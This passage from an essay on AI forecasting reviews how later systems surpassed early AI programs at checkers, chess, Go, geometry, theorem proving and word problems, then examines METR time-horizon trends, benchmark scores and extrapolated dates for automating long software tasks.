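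## What later work on the same tasks showed

We now have more than sixty years of later results on the five early programs' tasks, a kind of evidence Dreyfus lacked for Quillian's program. Computers can do all five tasks at least as well as skilled people, but outside propositional logic this took decades. For some tasks, bigger versions of the early methods were enough, while others needed very different methods.

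### The missing sequels

Newell and Ernst retired the General Problem Solver in 1967. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell worked increasingly on the limitations that kept his early models from becoming a general theory of the mind.

In 1972 Dreyfus looked for work that had built on the other programs and found very little. He reported nothing further from Gelernter about the geometry machine. Evans had planned a more general version of ANALOGY with a richer way of describing objects. He hoped it would help the General Problem Solver consider a whole problem instead of one subgoal at a time, and that it might improve its own rules. Evans warned that this last part could be very difficult, and Dreyfus found nothing more about the plan in print.

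Dreyfus somewhat overstated the case. Charniak's CARPS extended STUDENT's approach from algebra to calculus. In 1970, Patrick Winston of MIT wrote a program that learned to describe structures such as arches by comparing examples, much as ANALOGY compared figures. Bobrow and Evans had also written their programs as doctoral students, and people often change subjects after a doctorate, so the lack of a sequel is weak evidence that a method had failed.

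The record in chess was easier to follow because programs kept playing. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Greenblatt's program did much better, but Dreyfus reported that it then lost every tournament game for two years. He thought it had reached saturation, as he expected of a digital computer.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagreed sharply about his findings.

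Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments partly on the combinatorial explosion, particularly in programs that have to work out which pieces of a large body of knowledge to combine. If a problem requires three facts, a program that stores 100 facts has 161,700 sets of three to choose from. One that stores 1,000 has about 166 million, so a blind search takes about a thousand times as long.

Lighthill found the same obstacle in theorem proving, where the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. Programs did well only when people had built a great deal of detailed knowledge of the subject into them. In chess, programs had reached the level of an English county club player. Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written the scoring functions, since the computer mainly contributed speed. He considered a program that could solve many kinds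 of problems "as remote as ever."

Lighthill made a partial exception for Terry Winograd, whose program discussed colored blocks on an imaginary table in typed English. It carried out commands and asked for clarification when they were ambiguous. But it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a very small world, and Lighthill expected attempts to enlarge that world to fail because of the combinatorial explosion.

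The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, which was why they studied heuristics. Nobody yet knew how much good heuristics could achieve. But he acknowledged that nobody was close to getting a program to create its own heuristics.

McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, also said that the field had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but he was more critical of his colleagues than Sutherland was. Every so often, he wrote, someone invented a general scheme, such as the one behind the General Problem Solver, and believed it could handle any kind of problem. Some of these people then published forecasts that might have come true if the scheme had worked as they believed. This explanation, that the forecasts failed because the methods could not do what their inventors assumed, is close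 to Dreyfus's objection.

McCarthy also complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper saying so, without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. Such a paper gives readers no way to judge what the next program could do.

Lighthill's report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. He was right that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that learned and handled a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about later dates. But he also wrote that recognizing handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach," and by the late 1990s banks were using trained networks to read handwritten checks.

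### Checkers, from Samuel to a proof

How long it took to solve checkers depends on what counts as solving it. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, distinguished three senses. Samuel had solved the game "publicly," because people believed he had. Chinook had solved it practically by becoming the best player in the world. No one had yet proved the result of perfect play. Counting from Samuel's 1959 paper, the public solution took 3 years, the practical solution 37 and the proof 48.

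Jonathan Schaeffer's group began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Its main opponent was Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In a 14-game exhibition match in December 1990, Tinsley won one game and drew the other 13. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) wrote in *CHINOOK* that nobody had come closer to beating him in a match in over 40 years. Tinsley narrowly won the 1992 title match against Chinook and withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

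Chinook used the same basic approach as Samuel's program, looking ahead and scoring positions by weighted features. It searched much deeper, and its designers tuned the weights by hand instead of having the program learn them. They also gave it an endgame database, which worked like a perfected version of Samuel's rote learning. For every position with few enough pieces, the database recorded whether perfect play led to a win, a loss or a draw.

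The proof came from combining the database with a search from the start of the game. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, describe it as follows:

1. They worked out every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. Each capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result the program already knows. The finished database covered 39 trillion positions.
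2. They searched forward from the opening until every relevant line of play reached the database or a result the program could prove. To save time, they started from a line of play that human experts considered best.
3. They ignored moves that could not change the answer. Of about 300 possible three-move openings, they had to solve only 19.

Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Proving this required a forward search of only about 10¹⁴ of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million.

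Slow hardware caused a large part of the delay. The group took seven years to compute the eight-piece database, finishing in 1996, and then stopped because the full problem was still too hard. When they resumed in 2001, they recomputed the database in a month.

### Chess and the value of nine more moves

In 1973 McCarthy had a £250 bet that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978. He lost it when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program of the time. McCarthy had also predicted that master-level play would take more than better tree search, and that programs would have to recognize patterns and understand "chess ideas," such as how to use a rook and an advanced pawn together.

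On this point he and Dreyfus largely agreed, and both were wrong. Belle, a chess machine with special search hardware, earned a master rating in 1983. In 1997, 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Dreyfus reported that Greenblatt's program once spent 15 minutes considering 26,000 alternatives, or about 29 a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, about seven million times as many. With 30 choices per move and ideal pruning, searching one move deeper multiplies the work by √30, or about 5.5. By this rough calculation, a computer seven million times as fast can look only about nine moves further ahead.

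Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion cancels most of the gain from faster hardware. But looking nine moves further ahead, with a scoring function that grandmasters had helped design, was enough to beat the best human player. Nobody could have worked this out from the growth rate alone, because the result also depends on how far ahead a program has to look to play well.

### Go and learned judgment

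The same approach did not work for Go. The game has about 250 choices per move, and nobody could write a good scoring function, because a stone's value often depends on what happens much later in another part of the board. Albert Zobrist wrote an early Go program in 1968, and for decades even moderately strong amateurs could beat its successors.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. It still searched, but trained networks suggested which moves to examine and estimated who was winning. The networks learned first from about 30 million positions in human games, then from games AlphaGo played against itself. The following year, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned entirely from self-play, and beat the earlier version 100 games to none.

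McCarthy was certain that a successful Go program would need to divide a position into smaller problems and combine the answers. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do this, so if it does something similar, it learned to.

### Geometry without the diagram

The first big advance on the geometry machine came in the late 1970s, when the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün developed a method that turns geometry into algebra and uses neither heuristics nor diagrams. For example, suppose AB equals AC in triangle ABC, and we want to prove that the line from A to the midpoint of BC is perpendicular to BC.

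1. Put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The midpoint of BC is (1, 0).
2. The premise says that *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − 2)² + *y*², which simplifies to 4*x* − 4 = 0.
3. The conclusion says that A is directly above or below the midpoint, so *x* − 1 = 0.
4. The conclusion is the premise divided by 4, so it follows.

Harder problems have many equations, and the program repeatedly divides the conclusion by the premises. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds except in special cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. By the late 1980s researchers had used the method to prove hundreds of theorems, many much harder than Gelernter's. Like Wang's logic program, it was a plain algorithm that did far better than a program that imitated a student.

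The next advance, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), brought back much of Gelernter's design. It draws conclusions from a figure by fixed rules. When it gets stuck, it adds a point or line and tries again, as the geometry machine did with the trapezoid. A language model trained on 100 million artificial examples suggests what to add. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. The average gold medalist would have solved about 26 of them.

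Its designers also ran the kind of ablation that Gelernter's group did not. The rules alone solved 14 problems. Adding hand-written heuristics for constructing extra points raised this to 18, and the trained model raised it to 25. The old approach therefore contributed more than half of the successes, but learning raised the system's performance from that of a good student to that of a medalist.

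In 2025, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved its geometry problem. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, so nobody had to supply coordinates or translate the problems into a formal language.

### From *Principia* to the Riemann hypothesis

Simon and Newell had predicted that by 1967 a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The first strong candidate came in 1996. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra behind propositional logic. Two say that the order and grouping of "or" do not matter. The third is:

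not-(not-(*x* or *y*) or not-(*x* or not-*y*)) = *x*

Mathematicians had failed for sixty years to settle whether the Robbins axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra. William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they are after a search of about eight days. EQP was built for reasoning with equations in general, but the proof also relied on human work. Steve Winker had already shown that proving any of several simpler statements would be enough, and McCune chose the limits on the search.

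This was the same kind of work that had begun in the 1950s, done on far better machines and with far better ways of discarding useless formulas. It did not lead to a steady stream of important theorems. Most open problems are much harder to reduce to a short list of equations.

That changed in 2026, when language models began to solve famous problems. In April, the project history of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, recorded a new proof about Ramsey numbers that an OpenAI model had found. Ramsey numbers concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that the company had written out its results fully in Lean.

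On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates this number to within about 1.1 million.

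The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the steps with several proof checkers the next day. No version is easy for people to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce one, it passed 250,000 pages.

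As with the Logic Theorist's proofs, anyone with a suitable program can check this proof mechanically, so we don't have to trust the system that found it. But unlike the Logic Theorist, Claude learned from human writing, including mathematics, and nobody gave it a short list of methods to try.

People still supplied some of the structure. Riemann had chosen the statement, and Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting in which he thought two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This resembles the partnership Dreyfus recommended, except that the machine also contributed one of the main ideas.

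### Story problems

Fifty years after STUDENT, algebra word problems were still hard for computers. In 2014 Nate Kushman and colleagues trained a program on several hundred problems from an algebra website, and it solved almost 70% of the problems they tested it on. It learned which sets of equations tended to go with which wording, so people no longer had to write the sentence patterns. But it could only fill in equation forms it had seen in training.

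Large language models removed that restriction. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems on GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school story problems. Because the model had learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, it could handle paraphrases, pronouns and lists of fruit without Bobrow's operator words or his rule for age problems.

The weakness that Charniak found in STUDENT took longer to disappear. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to grade-school math problems. In a problem about counting kiwis, they added that some were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the small ones from the total. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered problems, some by more than half. These models were far more capable than STUDENT, but they could still score well on the original problems while being prone to mistakes that few people would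 make.

### Visual analogies

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell worked on how a program can decide which relations matter, a problem Evans had left open. Their program, Copycat, solved analogies between strings of letters. For example, given that *abc* changes to *abd*, it had to find a matching change for *xyz*. The obvious rule, to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, fails because nothing follows *z*. Copycat could then work from the other end of the string, replacing *x* with the letter before it to get *wyz*.

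Copycat built its description of a puzzle while working on it, and could replace one description with another. This was an advance on ANALOGY, which finished describing the figures before searching for an answer. But Mitchell and Hofstadter still supplied the concepts, such as "successor" and "opposite," and the program worked only with letters.

Later programs in Evans's style did better on actual tests. In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell described one that solved 32 of 34 puzzles from a difficult intelligence test, about as many as the best college students they studied. Like ANALOGY, it worked from descriptions of the figures that people had written by hand.

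Networks that learned from the pictures themselves beat the average human score on one large set of puzzles in 2019. Other researchers then found that a network could usually pick the right answer without seeing the puzzle. The wrong answers were all small variations on the right one, so the right one had the most in common with the other choices. By 2020 networks did well on a corrected version too, though only after training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI tests avoid this kind of preparation by using new rules in each puzzle.

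### How long the second step took

The table compares early programs with the first strong results on the same kind of task. It includes chess and Go because Dreyfus used them to mark the limits of digital computers.

| Task | Early program | Strong performance | Years between | What worked | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 1956 | Wang's program, 1958 | 2 | A fixed procedure | The same theorems |
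| Checkers | 1959 | Chinook, 1996 | 37 | Deep search and endgame databases | Look-ahead and weighted features |
| Chess | 1958 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 39 | Very fast search | Look-ahead and a scoring function |
| Go | 1968 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 48 | Trained networks guiding a search | Search |
| Geometry | 1959 | AlphaGeometry, 2024 | 65 | A trained model working with fixed rules | Deduction, and adding to the figure when stuck |
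| New theorems | 1956 | Robbins problem, 1996; Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 40; 70 | Search with equations; a language model | Proofs that a machine can check |
| Story problems | 1964 | GPT-4, 2023 | 59 | A language model | Almost nothing |
| Visual analogies | 1964 | From descriptions, 1990; from pictures, 2020 | 26; 56 | Hand-written rules; trained networks | Relations between parts; multiple choice |

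Bar-Hillel's objection fits every row except the first. Researchers wrote most of the early programs within a few years, and the second step usually took more than ten times as long.

Years are only a rough measure of difficulty. Far more people worked on these problems in 2016 than in 1959, so the second step was even larger in effort than in time. But part of the delay was spent waiting for faster computers, which the rest of the computer industry was developing anyway. The dates also depend on what counts as success. Gelernter's machine could already solve school examination problems in 1960, so the 65 years in geometry are the time it took to get from a high school final to an olympiad medal.

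### Were the early programs on the right path?

Much of this history supports Dreyfus. A faster version of STUDENT would never have understood ordinary English, and a larger list of relations would not have let ANALOGY see a drawing. In Go, geometry and story problems, programs lacked an ability that nobody knew how to write down as rules. Researchers achieved it by training networks on data, the rival approach.

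But the early work contributed more than Dreyfus allowed. Programs came to beat the best human players at chess and checkers mostly through deeper search, using features that people had chosen. Researchers also built on Samuel's learning methods. In 1988 Richard Sutton developed the idea of learning from a deeper search into a general theory of learning from successive predictions. A few years later, Gerald Tesauro used that theory to train a backgammon program to nearly championship level through self-play. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to favor the moves its own search had chosen. Samuel's program was a step toward these systems, though nobody could have shown that in 1959.

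Dreyfus's predictions about machines have held up less well than his criticism of AI methods. Digital computers have passed the limits he set for them in chess, Go, mathematical proof and everyday language. His defenders can point out that the systems that handle language are neural networks, and that he had not ruled out learning by such networks. But these networks run on digital computers, and Deep Blue and EQP did not use neural networks.

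Whether the direction objection succeeded depends partly on what counts as more work of the same kind. If that means hand-written rules, most of the later successes used other methods. But AlphaGo directly extended the checkers player's approach if the kind is search combined with a learned scoring function. Dreyfus gave no rule for deciding when two methods are the same, so both sides can cite much of the later work as support.

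Hindsight also affects which programs we compare. We remember Samuel's self-play because it later became important, and we can easily forget early ideas that led nowhere. Someone in 1965 would have had to pick out the useful ideas without knowing what they would lead to.

Even complete success on one of these tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence. Chinook could not play chess, and Deep Blue could not prove a theorem about triangles. A single language model can solve story problems, write proofs and answer questions about pictures, which is better evidence of generality than mastery of any one task. But all five of the original tasks have answers that someone can check, and success on them is a poor guide to performance on work where people cannot easily tell a good result from a bad one.

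## Trend measurements of current systems

Unlike Simon and Newell in 1957, forecasters today can give the same tasks to dozens of AI systems and plot the results against their release dates. They can extend the trend to make a dated forecast, then soon check it against newer systems.

A measured trend is easier to criticize than a claim that machines now think, because it has a stated scale. Critics can examine the tasks, the scoring and the curve separately.

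### Scaling laws

Some of the most precise trends in AI are about training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text.

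In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and the text became, since nobody can predict every word another person will write.

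For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token then rises from about 14% to 16%.

The formula is useful to a company planning an expensive training run. But it contains no term for specific abilities such as algebra or chess, so it can't be used to predict whether the larger model will solve a problem that the smaller one could not. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results and has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. To forecast what AI systems will be able to do, researchers have to measure their abilities directly.

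### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating each system by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. They call the result the system's time horizon. METR estimates it as follows:

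1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. The AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
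4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve in the third step has the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 1. The system then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

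The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the system's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

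| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Going from 2 seconds to 12 hours in seven years takes a little over 14 doublings, or about one every six months, but the pace has not been steady. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

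By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170, but the newest models failed few of them. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update in November and reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the doubling time is four months.

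### Turning a doubling time into a date

To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and a target, then multiplies by the doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

Kwa and colleagues used a month-long software task as their target. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, or 3.8 doublings. The table starts from that model's release in February 2026 and gives dates for both a working month and a working year of 2,000 hours.

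| Target, at 50% success | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| One working year | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by almost a year and the second by nearly two. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours instead of 12, every date would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months depending on the doubling time.

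The required success rate affects the forecast date more than the error in the starting estimate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was a little over an hour, so it would have to double about seven times to reach month-long tasks. That would happen in mid-2028 on the fast trend and in 2030 on the slow one.

Kwa and colleagues wrote that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results generalized to real software work. Simon's forecasts included no rate and no such condition, so nobody could tell which part had failed until the ten years were nearly up.

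### Two forecasts that later systems tested

On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours.

Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December even at the old seven-month doubling time, and to nearly 80 hours at a four-month doubling time.

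Greenblatt, by contrast, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, so he concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

Within months, both forecasters could see that their forecasts were off and by roughly how much. Neither result settles the long-run rate of progress, because measurements of a single new system are noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the previous model's time horizon was exactly five hours, the low end implies almost no progress in two and a half months, and the high end nearly four doublings.

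### How firm the numbers are

The interval is so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores on them were legitimate, so the drop shows how much the estimate depends on a handful of tasks.

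A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. METR took the same model's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve stayed high for longer tasks and then fell more steeply, so the 80% horizon almost doubled.

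The human times are also rough. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that errors as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

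If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old system's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests, as one example, that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

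Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

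Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the 228 tasks they studied only go up to about 30 hours, and they warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could become flatter or steeper beyond that. The dates for horizons of a working month and a working year both depend on this longer range, where the tasks provide no data.

### From poor to good on three benchmarks

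A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Since 2025, AI systems have gone from very low scores to much higher ones on several benchmarks designed to be hard. Bar-Hillel expected this stage of progress to take the longest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles, each with a new rule | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 18 |
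| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 |

The later scores on the first two came from OpenAI's models, and the later score on the third came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The comparable step took 37 to 65 years in chess, checkers and geometry.

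The benchmarks make the second step look shorter than it was because they track progress only from the date the test was published. The Logic Theorist was a first attempt at its task, but the model that scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 came after decades of work on neural networks. The test's designers had also picked puzzles that such models could not yet do, so a low first score on a benchmark like this partly reflects the choice of questions.

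Developers can also aim for a high score on a published test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of puzzle or problem, as it was for Wang's program after he had studied its failures. This seems less likely for the Remote Labor Index, because its projects are jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, and an AI system gets credit only if people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is the smallest of the three in percentage points, but it is probably the best evidence that the gains carry over to useful work. The best system still failed on more than half of the projects.

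Trends also become harder to measure as scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared Tier 4 saturated once models had solved nearly every problem. A later model may be far better at mathematics but can score only slightly higher on that benchmark.

### Reliability

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly changed version of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

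The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. But the drop from about 97% to 86% does not depend on how the exam compares with ordinary questions. It comes from asking the same models the same sort of question more than once, much as Charniak imagined changing the cities in STUDENT's problem about gas.

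Small error rates add up in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will get all the steps of a 20-step task right only 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and the system never notices them. Current systems notice many of their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues give this as one reason for the growth in time horizons.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple model in which a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew longer by one 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would put the 80% horizon at about four hours. METR's curve gives a little over one hour, so the model fails on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. Some of this gap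 may come from the shape of METR's curve, since other reasonable curves give 80% horizons up to twice as long.

### Real research work

AI companies now have records of how often their systems succeed at tasks that staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

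A 46% success rate on such tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, but METR had measured 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this kind of gap discredits the famous charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal results with estimates that convert a broader index of AI capability into METR time horizons. For September 1, this conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

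These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from other tests rather than measured by METR. The 80% level is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the jobs that staff hand over are impossible or badly described, no system can reach 80% at any task length. As AI agents improve, researchers may also give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate.

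Still, many of the tasks would have to be bad to explain a hundredfold difference, and METR gives reasons to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR also likens its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would be faster. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

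Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against applying METR's horizon to every kind of job than against the measurement itself. OpenAI's rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so progress on real work is also fast, though it started from a lower level.

### What lies beyond the measured range

A trend can show that a number is rising quickly without showing that any value of it would amount to reaching the goal. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, faced this problem when they used time horizons to forecast a system so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They had to choose a time horizon for such a system, but acknowledged that it was unclear what the number should be, or whether any finite number would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much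 AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict.

The difficulty is greater for work that depends on judgment. METR's November update included a task in which AI models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model could double its horizon on coding tasks several times without improving at either of these tasks, and the coding trend would look the same.

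A trend also cannot show that its causes will continue. METR estimates the time horizons on its plot without using release dates, and researchers found the exponential growth in the results rather than predicting it from a theory. To know whether the growth will last, they have to examine what is causing it.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of total computing power, so its use could grow much faster than the total, but only until it made up a large share. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

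AI's contribution to AI research could instead speed up the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research on AI probably explained most of the increase. If so, better systems are helping to produce the next ones, and the doubling time could keep getting shorter.

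How much AI speeds up research overall depends on the parts of research it does not speed up. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set the company's research priorities then and judged which results to pursue.

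## Whether forecasts from current AI commit the fallacy

OpenAI has set a deadline of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, as Simon and Newell set deadlines for their forecasts in 1957. Some critics think the reasoning behind such goals has hardly changed since then. Others think the comparison is out of date, because a single model now does many kinds of work and forecasters have years of results to extrapolate from.

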